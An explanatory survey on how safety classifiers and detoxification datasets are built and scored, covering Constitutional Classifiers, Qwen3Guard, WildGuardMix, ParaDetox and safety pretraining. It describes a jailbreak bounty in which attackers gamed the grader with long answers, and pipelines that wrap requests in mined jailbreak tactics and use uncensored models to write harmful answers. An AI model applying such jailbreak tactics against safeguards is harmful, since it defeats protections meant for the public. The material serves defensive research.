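Ordinary users rarely ask about the most serious dangers, and few know how to get around a chatbot's rules. Developers therefore use red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude protected by harm detectors. About 183 of them actively took part. They tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

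Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, and they give a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The payout averaged about $20 an hour, or $840 for each of the 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave.

People adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, so the attacks reveal its weak points. Many of the most successful participants exploited the automatic grader instead of the detectors. For example, some got the model to give very long answers, which were likely to match more items on the grader's checklist whether or not they would help a criminal. This adaptation also limits the attacks' value as training data, because a few hundred attacks on one system's weak points represent a small part of the inputs a detector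 will receive.

This exercise tested detectors that were already trained, but attacks can also be used as training data. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's next generation of detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data, which implies that other attackers' work was.

### Getting a model to write harmful answers

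A language model can write examples far faster than people can, but the most capable chatbots have had safety training and usually refuse to write harmful ones. If a pipeline requests a harmful answer and stores the resulting refusal under the label "harmful", a detector trained on that record learns to classify refusals as harmful.

This was less of a problem in 2022. Markov and colleagues prompted GPT-3, a model from before such safety training was standard, to write their first examples in categories with little public data. Their template for self-harm specified a narrator, a type of text, how good the spelling should be, and an unrelated word, such as "camera", that had to appear. Random changes to these details kept the examples from sounding alike.

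Later builders have had to choose their generators more carefully. One option is a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. The Qwen team used Qwen2.5-72B-Base to write unsafe answers because its assistant models rarely produced them, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. Another option is a "helpful-only" model, which has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic has such models internally. Outside groups often use "uncensored" models, whose makers have removed refusals from the training data. Rao and colleagues included three from the Dolphin family among the models that wrote answers for WildGuardMix.

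None of these choices is fully reliable. Base models are harder to steer because they continue a text instead of following an instruction. Sharma and colleagues found that even helpful-only models sometimes refuse or go off topic, and they say it is crucial to filter out these answers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are harm detectors trained mainly on synthetic data. Generating that data starts with a "constitution", a policy in ordinary language with separate lists of forbidden and permitted content. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and producing restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry, household products and the chemistry of cooking.

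The permitted list also contains phishing scams, ransomware and school shootings. These are harmful, but this detector is meant only to stop chemical weapons, and making it catch fraud as well would reduce its precision. Permitted topics matter as much as forbidden ones in this design, and detectors trained without examples of permitted topics performed much worse.

A helpful-only model then writes requests for every category on both lists, followed by harmful and harmless answers to each request. A second model removes accidental refusals.

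The pipeline then creates more examples by translating existing ones into other languages, paraphrasing them, changing the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot, wrapping requests in known jailbreak methods, and combining these changes. Each new version keeps the original's label, so this only works if the harm survives the rewriting. For the altered requests in their tests, Sharma and colleagues checked this by giving the original and altered versions to a helpful-only model. They dropped the altered version if the two answers had too little in common.

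The team also trained the first detectors on attacks that a language model generated from descriptions of known methods. They left this data out of the later detectors because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable. To reduce false alarms, they added a pool of harmless requests and answers, which came from outside contractors rather than customers' conversations.

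#### Training the detectors

The data was used to train two detectors, one for the user's messages and one for the chatbot's answers. The input detector is a language model that reads a description of the task, the conversation and an unfinished sentence. Its completion of that sentence classifies the conversation as harmful or not.

The output detector has to work while the answer is still being written. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer with tokens t₁ to t_T and a label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimizes

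loss = λ · L(t₁ … t_T) + Σₖ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁ … tₖ))

The first term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word. It keeps the model from losing its general knowledge of language. The sum runs over every position k in the answer. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimated probability moves away from the correct label.

Every opening of a harmful answer gets the label "harmful", even if its first sentences are innocent. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a harmful and a harmless answer begin with the same words, the standard penalty pushes the detector towards a 50% probability of harm for that shared opening. In a later detector, they gave more weight to the positions where it was most confident of harm, so that it could treat an innocent opening as harmless without a large penalty.

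Detectors also did better when they were trained from a base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku rather than from the finished assistant. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the assistant had already learned a broad idea of harm, which conflicted with the narrow rules in the constitution.

Finally, the team set the detectors' blocking thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false alarms below fixed limits. Although the pipeline was largely synthetic, this step relied partly on real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT.

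#### Results in use

Jailbreak attempts in an automated test about chemical weapons succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time with the detectors, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Sharma and colleagues also ran the system on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations to measure the effect on users. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The detectors increased the compute needed for each answer by 23.7%.

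People spent thousands of hours attacking an earlier prototype, not the system with this low refusal rate. The prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a usable product. A revised system that covered the prototype's broader subject matter refused about 1.74% and blocked more of a sample of the recorded attacks, but the attackers had been working against the prototype and had no chance to adapt to the revised system.

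Refusals are also more common in some topics than in others, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. Among 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the chemical-weapons detectors blocked an additional 3.4% of them, about nine times the increase for general traffic.

The 2026 version changed the detectors more than the data. An "exchange" detector reads each answer together with the request, so it can recognize a harmful answer in coded language that the user has explained earlier. To save computing, a much cheaper detector called a probe, which reads the chatbot's internal calculations, checks all traffic first. It passes about 5.5% of it to a larger detector, and the system combines their two scores. Cunningham and colleagues compare four stages of this work:

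| System | Share of live traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| Exchange detector | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is the share of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it flagged during the month ending January 1, 2026. The system ran as a "shadow" deployment, scoring live conversations without acting on them. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can hardly be higher than 0.05%.

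The drop to 0.05% is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% that the newer paper gives for the previous generation. Anthropic describes it as 87% because it starts from 0.38%, which is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations and comes from detectors with different settings. The evidence for better protection is also weaker than it appears in the table. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the previous generation, but the later figures are based on two, five and one. The reduction in computation is much larger than either of these uncertainties.

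### Qwen3Guard

Anthropic's first detectors covered a narrow subject, while Qwen3Guard has to detect harms ranging from violence to copyright violations, in many languages. Its training set has 1.19 million examples, of which 41% are prompts and 59% are answers.

To generate prompts, the Qwen team divided its policy into fine categories, collected a few starting examples for each, and used language models to write similar ones, a method called Self-Instruct. Models tend to repeat the most obvious examples, so the team also drew up keywords for each category and asked for prompts containing a specific keyword. In the explosives category, for instance, different prompts had to mention different materials. The examples then cover more of the category, but only the parts the team listed keywords for.

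The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes generating safe and unsafe prompts in pairs with similar wording, such as a question about how to make a bomb and the same question about a cake. If the phrase "how to make" appeared mainly in unsafe prompts, a detector could learn to treat it as a sign of danger. Within the pair, the phrase appears in both prompts, so it doesn't help to predict the label.

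Later projects have used the same idea on a larger scale. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a detector for AI agents, 74 openly available models wrote pairs of risky and harmless examples from descriptions of each risk. Using many models should give more varied text than using one, though models trained on much the same web pages may still produce similar text.

The Qwen team collected answers from human writers, assistant models and, for unsafe content, base models. It also collected text from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. The chain of thought can contain harmful details that the final answer leaves out, and a detector trained only on finished answers may perform worse on it because the style is different.

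Most public safety data are in English, so the team used its Qwen-MT model to translate examples into 15 more languages. The team then checked the translations for mixed languages, had a language model judge them and reviewed random samples by hand. In the final set, 27% of the examples are in Chinese, 22% in English and 10% in Korean. About 2.5%, or 30,000 examples, are in Thai, which is still three times as many as in all of ToxicChat.

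Translation produces more examples but adds no new kinds of harm. A Thai translation of an English insult still reflects what counts as an insult in English, and slurs or scams that exist only in Thai will be missing unless someone adds them separately. Thirteen languages make up about 95% of the data, while Qwen3Guard is meant to work in 119 languages and dialects. In most of them, it presumably relies on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned.

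### How WildGuardMix was assembled

WildGuardMix is smaller than Qwen3Guard's training set, but Rao and colleagues give an exact account of its contents. Its training portion has 86,759 items from these sources:

| Source | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts with an answer | 35,642 | 41.1% |
| Synthetic prompts alone | 36,237 | 41.8% |
| Synthetic items for hard-to-classify answers | 3,501 | 4.0% |
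| Prompts from older datasets by human writers | 9,491 | 10.9% |
| Prompts from real chatbot users | 1,888 | 2.2% |

The team first generated direct harmful requests for the dataset's harm categories. It then had GPT-4 write harmless counterparts, some that merely look dangerous and others about sensitive but acceptable topics.

The researchers turned direct requests into jailbreaks using tactics from real users. They searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, for prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. GPT-4 separated what each user wanted from the tactic the user had tried, such as setting the request in a story. The researchers then picked two to seven tactics at random and had a model rewrite a synthetic request with them. They did this for harmless requests too, so that a detector could not classify every elaborate prompt as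 an attack.

The researchers collected two answers to each of 17,821 prompts, one that complied and one that refused. They sent each prompt to a range of models with an added instruction to comply or to refuse. GPT-4 then labelled the answers, and the researchers reclassified those that had not turned out as intended. They also trained an early detector on a draft of the dataset and studied its mistakes. Many of the mistakes involved answers that complied but included warnings, so the researchers had GPT-4 write more answers of that kind.

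GPT-4 labelled the synthetic answers in the training portion, while people labelled the separate test portion. The team compared GPT-4's labels with human judgments on a sample of 500 items. Later users can easily overlook this difference in labelling. *GLiGuard*, for example, describes the training labels as human-annotated.

### What synthetic data gain and lose

Developers can generate as many synthetic examples as they want of harms that users seldom mention, and these examples can improve a detector considerably. Sharma and colleagues found that their detectors caught more jailbreaks as they added training data, and that using a wider range of rewriting methods generally helped too. When Rao and colleagues removed the synthetic jailbreaks from their training set, their detector's F1 on jailbreak prompts fell from 85.5% to 77.1%.

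More training text does not help a detector if the labels are poor. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled examples, and gave each the label that its prompt had asked for. Adding these examples made their detector worse. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) likewise treats all labels from the generating model as weak until someone has cleaned them.

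Realism is harder to judge, but the OpenAI team measured its effect on real traffic. They trained one detector on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic examples, and a third on all of these plus 60,000 labelled production examples. The table gives each detector's area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of harmful items in the test.

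| Category | Public data | With synthetic data | With production data as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Synthetic data improved detection of hate, hardly changed detection of self-harm and worsened detection of graphic violence, while real examples brought large gains in all four categories. The comparison is somewhat unfair to synthetic data because the team designed many of its synthetic examples to correct particular faults in the detector, such as a tendency to call any mention of "black women" hateful, rather than to resemble ordinary traffic. The comparison is also old, and current models write far more convincingly than GPT-3.

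WildGuardMix provides newer evidence in the same direction. When Rao and colleagues left out the 1,888 prompts from real users, only 2% of the training data, their detector's F1 fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat but by 0.2 points on WildGuardMix's own test of prompts. That test came from the same synthetic process as most of the training data, so it could not reveal the loss. The real prompts had rough labels from the OpenAI moderation tool, which scored only 25.4% on ToxicChat in the same study, so their wording may have been more useful than their labels. Some of the benefit may also be specific to ToxicChat, because the group that ran the chatbot demo behind ToxicChat also collected LMSYS-Chat-1M.

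Still, human-written text is not always more useful than synthetic text. Lin and colleagues compared detectors trained on different datasets by testing them on ToxicChat. Training on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, gave an F1 of 30.5%, slightly above the 28.4% from real Jigsaw comments. Training on ConvAbuse, which contains abusive messages that people sent to conversational systems, gave 51.6%. How closely the training texts match the setting where the detector will be used seems to matter more than whether people or machines wrote them.

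Some direct evidence also suggests that synthetic text can substitute for real text. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used uncensored models to rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. OpenAI's moderation tool still flagged 184 of the rewrites as harmful, and tests on those 184 pairs showed no significant difference between originals and rewrites. However, this is a fairly easy case because each rewrite started from a real post, whereas a model that generates examples from a category description must also predict what people would post.

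*NodeSyn* (2026) compared sets of test questions about self-harm by running a detector on the questions paired with chatbots' answers. The detector flagged 0.07% of the pairs with human-written questions, 0.19% with ordinary synthetic questions and 0.56% with questions from the project's own structured method. The synthetic questions may have led the chatbots to give more harmful answers, or their style may have made harm easier to detect. Flag rates alone can't show which explanation is right, and neither would mean that the questions are realistic.

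Several groups now try to make synthetic text more like text from real use. *Fence* (2026) pairs a model that generates examples with a second model that classifies examples as real or generated, so that the first can improve until its output is hard to distinguish from real text. This method still requires real examples, and the second model can only make the generated text resemble the real examples it has.

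OpenAI's team had tried a related idea inside the detector, using 100,000 unlabelled production texts to train it to represent public and production text in ways that were hard to tell apart. When the training set contained no synthetic or labelled production data, this raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281, much more than the synthetic examples had. After the team added 60,000 labelled production examples, the technique raised the score only from 0.621 to 0.632.

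## How datasets for rewriting harmful text are built and scored

People rarely write both a rude and a polite version of the same message, so dataset builders have to produce the acceptable versions themselves. ParaDetox (Logacheva et al.) introduced a cheap way to do this with online workers, and most later datasets copy or adapt it.

### The ParaDetox procedure

The team took 7,000 sentences each from Jigsaw's comments, Reddit and Twitter. They chose short sentences, of 5 to 20 tokens, that a toxicity detector scored above 0.8. Each sentence then went through up to three tasks on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka:

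1. **Rewriting.** Three workers each try to remove the offense and keep the meaning. A worker who thinks this is impossible can choose "I can't rewrite the text" and give a reason.
2. **Checking the meaning.** Workers compare the rewrite with the original and decide whether the two mean the same.
3. **Checking for toxicity.** Workers read the rewrite and decide whether it contains insults or swear words.

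Three to five people answered each check. The team gave more weight to answers from workers who often agreed with the others, and kept a rewrite only if the combined answer had confidence above 90%.

The writers earned two cents for a page of five sentences, and only for rewrites that passed both checks. They could also earn money by marking a sentence as impossible to rewrite, but only if another worker agreed. Workers therefore had no reason to invent a bad rewrite for a sentence that couldn't be rewritten, but they couldn't get paid for skipping everything either.

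The process produced 20,437 rewrites of 12,610 sentences for about $812. The other 40% of the sentences had no accepted rewrite. Jigsaw's comments were the hardest to rewrite, with 3,054 of 7,000 rewritten, compared with 4,947 from Reddit. Removing or replacing a common swear word made up 28% of the edits to Reddit sentences but only 3% of the edits to Jigsaw's, so the rudeness in Jigsaw's comments was probably more often part of the writer's meaning.

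Most workers made few changes, about 1.4 edits per sentence. Some went too far and replaced ordinary words such as "dead" and "murder" with euphemisms. A model trained on their rewrites can learn to soften plain statements of fact.

*MultiParaDetox* (2024) adapts the three tasks to other languages. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) added German, Hindi, Amharic, Arabic and Chinese, using two or three native speakers per language instead of crowd workers. Its data became the basis of the TextDetox shared tasks, public competitions in which teams run their rewriters on the same test sentences and the organizers score the results.

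The 2025 competition covered 15 languages, with 600 test sentences in each. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers told annotators to delete toxic words only when they could not rephrase them. The French group tried generating the rewrites with language models, but found biases in the results and had a linguist write all 600 by hand. The Hebrew group had people correct a model's first drafts, with instructions to look for missing content, new information and excessive softening.

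### Language models as writers

Other researchers have handed the writing over to language models completely. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Loop*, first repeated the ParaDetox procedure with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, doing all three tasks. They then trained the same rewriter on the human version and on the model's version, and scored both with automatic tools:

| Training data | Non-toxicity | Similarity of meaning | Fluency |
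|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini rewrites | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

The rewriter trained on GPT-4o-mini's text moved considerably further from the original meaning than the one trained on the other dataset. That is a serious drawback in a task that is supposed to preserve meaning, although Yuan and colleagues call the two datasets comparable in quality.

The team then used the same method on hate speech to build ParaDeHate. They started with 11,905 posts from four existing datasets. GPT-4o-mini failed to rewrite 4,103 of them, mostly by refusing, but rewrote 474 of those when given a longer prompt about respectful communication. The finished dataset has 8,276 pairs and cost $3.39 in OpenAI fees. About 30% of the original posts are missing, and these are probably among the most hateful.

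The published counts also suggest that the two quality checks did nothing:

11,905 − 4,103 + 474 = 8,276

The dataset includes every post that GPT-4o-mini managed to rewrite, so the checks for meaning and toxicity apparently rejected none. In ParaDetox, only a small part of the workers' rewrites passed. GPT-4o-mini may well write better than workers paid less than half a cent per sentence, but it was also used to check its own rewrites.

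Yuan and colleagues report no human evaluation of ParaDeHate. When they replicated ParaDetox, they compared GPT-4o-mini's checks with automatic tools and found an agreement (kappa) of 0.55 on meaning and 0.72 on toxicity. Agreement between two kinds of software can't establish whether a reader would accept the rewrites. In one published pair, for example, the original post says that Donald Trump called the politician Maxine Waters unintelligent but forgot to add a string of racist and sexist insults, which the writer supplies. The rewrite, in which Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors", removes the slurs but also loses the writer's contempt, which was the point of the post.

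*AraDetox* (El-Haj, 2026) provides the human evaluation that ParaDeHate lacks. The dataset starts with 10,500 harmful Arabic posts from ten older collections. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrote every post in four varieties of Arabic (Modern Standard, Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian), producing eight rewrites per post, or 84,000 in total.

El-Haj's team prompted the models to write as the original author, keep the criticism and its target, and not explain or rebut anything. Sometimes a model refused or described the post instead of rewriting it ("The speaker appears unhappy with the government's stance"), and the team had it try again. Yuan and colleagues dropped posts that GPT-4o-mini still refused after a second prompt, so AraDetox should contain more of the difficult posts than their dataset does.

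Three native speakers, who did not know that language models had written the texts, judged all eight rewrites of 300 posts:

| Writer and variety | Offense removed | Meaning kept | New content added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, Modern Standard | 92.9% | 92.6% | 12.4% |
| Gemini, three dialects | 91.9–92.4% | 89.4–91.7% | 13.8–17.5% |
| GPT-5, Modern Standard | 87.3% | 86.3% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5, three dialects | 87.3–87.6% | 91.6–91.8% | 24.2–24.8% |

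The judges agreed well, with kappas between 0.72 and 0.80. However, a good rewrite has to pass all three tests, and El-Haj doesn't report how many do. For GPT-5's Gulf rewrites, the three failure rates are about 13%, 8% and 25%, so between about 25% and 46% of the rewrites have at least one fault, depending on how much the failures overlap. Some of the 13% may be posts that had no offense to remove, a case the judges could mark separately.

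The sample also took 30 posts from each of the ten collections, although the collections contributed very different numbers of posts to the dataset. The rates for all 84,000 rewrites could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than those in the sample.

### The joint score

Researchers usually combine three measurements into one number, the joint score J. For n harmful texts x₁ to xₙ and their rewrites y₁ to yₙ,

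J = (1/n) · Σᵢ STA(yᵢ) · SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) · FL(yᵢ)

Each measurement lies between 0 and 1. Style transfer accuracy (STA) is the probability of "not toxic" that a detector assigns to the rewrite. Similarity (SIM) measures how close the rewrite is in meaning to the original. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and SIM is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is close to 1 for texts with similar content. Logacheva and colleagues measured fluency (FL) with a model trained to recognize grammatical sentences.

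The score multiplies the three for each rewrite, so a rewrite has to do reasonably well on all of them. It then averages the products across texts, so a rewriter can't offset a rude but faithful rewrite of one text with a polite but unrelated rewrite of another.

Take the mildly rude complaint "Your stupid update deleted my files." The measurements below are invented but realistic.

| Rewrite | STA | SIM | FL | Product |
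|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your update deleted my files. | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Your update restored my files. | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Your stupid update deleted my files. | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The first rewrite deletes the insult and keeps the complaint. The second turns the complaint into its opposite, but it scores almost the same as the first because it has the same topic and nearly the same words. The third copies the original and gets a low product, as the score is designed to do. The average of the three is J = 0.59. A person who answered yes or no to each question would accept only the first, for a score of 0.33.

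### Where the automatic measurements fail

Real rewriting programs make the same kind of mistake as the second rewrite. Logacheva and colleagues tested CondBERT, an older program that replaces toxic words with others that fit the sentence. It changed "your types of examples are idiotic" to "your types of examples are very interesting". The researchers scored several programs automatically, then had people judge a sample of 200 sentences. A rewrite counted as good only if it was non-toxic, faithful and fluent.

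| Rewriter | Automatic J | Good according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes words on a list of swear words | 0.46 | 21% |
| CondBERT | 0.62 | 15% |
| ParaGeDi, which paraphrases the whole sentence | 0.62 | 37% |
| Language model trained on ParaDetox | 0.68 | 76% |

CondBERT and ParaGeDi have the same automatic score, but people accepted more than twice as many of ParaGeDi's rewrites. The automatic and human joint scores were almost uncorrelated across the rewriters. The trained model also had a slightly higher automatic score than the human-written rewrites in the test set, which scored 0.66.

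One problem with SIM is that it compares the rewrite with the toxic original, so every change lowers the score, even removing the insult. Human rewrites in ParaDetox averaged 0.77, while deleting swear words scored 0.93 and copying the sentence scored 1. Similarity scores can also be too high when a rewrite loses the original meaning. In AraDetox, every rewrite scored above the similarity threshold of 0.70, but human judges found that between 7% and 14% of the sampled rewrites had lost the meaning.

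STA depends on how accurate its detector is. When Yuan and colleagues scored unchanged hate-speech posts, the detector classified 31% of them as non-toxic, so a rewriter could get a full STA score on those posts without changing anything. Some of the posts may have been mislabeled, but a detector trained mostly on rude comments can also miss hatred that contains no swear words.

The third measurement has caused the most trouble in the shared tasks. For the 2024 competition, the organizers replaced the grammar model with chrF, which counts the short strings of characters a rewrite shares with a human-written one. chrF gives a low score to a good rewrite that uses different words. If the human reference were "Your update deleted my files", "After your update, all my documents were gone" would score low even though it is fluent.

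### Language models as judges

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) checked these measurements against human ratings of about 16,600 rewrites from 20 systems in nine languages. The team calculated rank correlations, which are high when a measurement puts rewrites in the same order as people do. The correlation between chrF and human ratings of fluency was near zero in five languages, including English. The old joint score did worse than both of the team's proposed replacements in all nine languages.

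Their replacement toxicity metric compares the detector's scores for the original, the rewrite and a human-written reference. A rewrite gets 0 if it is more toxic than the original and 1 if it is at least as neutral as the reference. Their replacement fluency metric uses a model built to judge translations, which takes all three texts as input together.

The team also asked six language models to judge the rewrites. The results depended on the question:

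- **Toxicity.** The models usually agreed with people better than the improved detector score did, with Chinese as the only exception. GPT-4.1-mini did well in every language.
- **Fluency.** Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, agreed best with people in Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Ukrainian, but the translation model was clearly better in Amharic and Chinese.
- **Meaning.** A similarity score that also used the human reference did better than the language models in six of the nine languages.

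The team trained a much smaller Llama model on human ratings of 14 of the systems and tested it on the other six. It was the best at judging toxicity in five languages and did well at judging meaning in most. Training on human ratings seems to help more with both than using a larger general-purpose model.

The human ratings also have a weakness. Annotators judged toxicity by choosing whether the original or the rewrite was more toxic, so a rewrite that is still offensive, but less so, counts as a success on that question.

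The choice of judge can change which system ranks first. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a rewriter that came first in several languages under the competition's automatic score. Under a language-model judge trained on human preferences, it ranked third, both in languages with training pairs and in those without.

### When the harm is in the meaning

Better scoring can't help with texts that have no good rewrite. If a text is harmful only because of what it means, any rewrite that keeps the meaning will be just as harmful. "Your stupid update deleted my files" can be rewritten because removing the insult leaves the complaint intact. But one of the sentences that ParaDetox workers gave up on says that feminists can't be good mothers or wives. It contains no rude word, and a faithful, polite paraphrase would make the same claim. Likewise, polite instructions for making a nerve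 agent are as dangerous as rude ones.

AraDetox contains cases of this kind because its models had to rewrite almost everything. One post calls atheists cattle. Gemini's Modern Standard version removes the animal comparison but still insults the whole group by saying that atheists have deficient thinking. GPT-5's version is milder, saying that some atheists lack logic in how they present "these issues", but it narrows the claim from all atheists to some and adds a debate that the original does not mention. Both rewrites roughly follow the prompt, but neither is both faithful and acceptable.

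Most dataset builders avoid the problem by leaving such texts out. *MultiParaDetox* restricts its data to explicit toxicity. Dementieva and colleagues limited their new datasets to vulgar or profane language and excluded deep insults and hatred towards people or groups. Even so, their annotators rewrote only 1,103 of 3,521 German candidates and 1,181 of 2,100 Arabic ones. For the Japanese part of the 2025 competition, the annotator reviewed 3,488 sentences from an anonymous forum to get 600 pairs. Some of the rejected sentences were harmless, but most were entirely toxic.

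Automatic screening makes the selection even milder. For the French data, a language model first filtered out sentences it classified as impossible to rewrite, which removed about half of the most toxic Reddit sentences and 22% of the moderately toxic ones.

Leaving these texts out makes sense for a competition, since scoring a rewriter on an impossible task would be unfair. But a rewriter trained only on successful pairs has no examples of declining to rewrite. Given a hateful claim, it will still produce a rewrite, probably by making the claim more polite or by changing its meaning without flagging the change. A dataset could include these texts with the label "cannot rewrite". ParaDetox's workers already supplied this label and their reasons for it. The software around the rewriter could then block the text or send it to a person.

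### Pairs of unsafe and safe answers

When a chatbot's answer is harmful, replacing it is often better than preserving its text. Because the answer responds to a request, the replacement only has to serve whatever is legitimate in that request. Each record in a dataset for this purpose contains a prompt, an unsafe answer and a safe answer.

The bribery example from PKU-SafeRLHF is a record of this kind. One answer explains how to pay the bribe, and the other recommends a lawyer. The second answer is useful to someone whose company faces a lawsuit, but it fails as a rewrite of the first because it gives the opposite advice. The joint score would penalize it for its low similarity to the unsafe answer, so this kind of data needs a different measure.

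Dataset builders can get the two answers separately, as the WildGuardMix team did by asking models for one answer that complied and one that refused. Answers collected this way differ in many ways besides safety, including length, tone and which model wrote them.

Another method derives the safe answer from the unsafe one. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic did this with a single model:

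1. The model, trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, answers a harmful request.
2. It receives a written principle, such as a rule against helping with crimes, and an instruction to criticize its answer accordingly.
3. It rewrites the answer to fix the faults it has identified.
4. The process repeats with other principles, and the final version becomes training data.

In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the first answer recommends an app for it. The critique points out that this invades the neighbor's privacy, and the revision advises against it and mentions the legal risk. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, so a critique in such a dataset is weak evidence of what was wrong with the first answer. The revisions were still usually less harmful, and for larger models, asking for a revision without a critique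 worked about as well.

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), from the Peking University group behind BeaverTails, turns the correction into a separate tool. Its training records contain a prompt x, an original answer y and a corrected answer c, written by people or by stronger language models. The corrector learns to make the corrected answer as probable as possible, given the other two, by minimizing

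loss = −log p(c | x, y)

averaged over the records. Many answers need no correction, and a model that had seen only faulty ones might change everything. Ji, Chen and colleagues therefore begin by training it to copy answers unchanged, and then train it on the corrections. Copying, which is a failure for a rewriter of toxic sentences, is the right behavior here whenever the first answer was already good.

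The corrector only reads text, so a developer can place it after any chatbot, including one whose internals are inaccessible. It adds a second round of writing for each answer. It also cannot start until the first answer is complete, so users wait longer than they would with a detector that checks each token as it appears.

A corrector should be scored on at least harm and usefulness, because a tool that replaced every answer with "I can't help with that" would get a perfect score for harmlessness. In the wifi example, a refusal and a suggestion to ask the neighbor for the password are equally harmless, but the suggestion also helps the user get online.

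## How detectors and rewriters shape a language model's training

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge. Developers then train the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They can filter and rewrite the pretraining text. In the second stage, they can also use a detector to score the model's answers, and those scores determine which answers the training reinforces.

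### Filtering

Developers filter a corpus by running a detector over every document and dropping those that score above a threshold. *Apertus* (2025) describes this step for an open multilingual language model. The developers trained a separate detector for each of nine languages, using equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples. They then dropped the 5% of documents in each language that scored highest for toxicity.

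Dropping a fixed 5% of a language's documents keeps the loss of text predictable, but the share doesn't change with how much of the text is toxic. If 1% of the documents are toxic, at least four in five of the dropped documents are harmless. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents stay in.

### Safety Pretraining

Maini and colleagues combined filtering with several kinds of rewriting. They trained small language models (1.7 billion parameters) and used a detector to filter 600 billion tokens of training text. To build the detector, they had an OpenAI model score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained a smaller model on the results. The abstract mentions 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4, but the appendix lists 30,000 web pages and 9,000 toxic texts from other sources. Harmful pages are rare, so when training larger versions of the detector, the team gave them 100 times the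 weight of safe pages. This catches more of them but causes more false alarms.

A page's score determined what happened to it:

| Score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 | Kept unchanged |
| 1–3 | Rewritten with context, in one of 12 styles such as a podcast or a classroom lecture |
| 4–5 | Turned into a dialogue in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely refuses and explains why |

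The rewritten pages total more than 100 billion tokens. The team also turned the refusal dialogues into "moral education" articles that teach the same moral lessons.

The last component was a harm tag, a special marker that the team inserted at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to about 5% of the text's length. A model trained on this text learns to assign the marker a higher probability near harmful content. The team's SafeBeam method uses that probability when the finished model generates text. It compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

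To test the models, the team gave them ordinary instruction training, including safety examples from WildGuardMix, and then trained them further on school math problems. The math problems are harmless, but this kind of training often weakens a model's refusals. Maini and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful prompts with which a model complied:

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | With harm tags and SafeBeam |
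|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction and safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After math training | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

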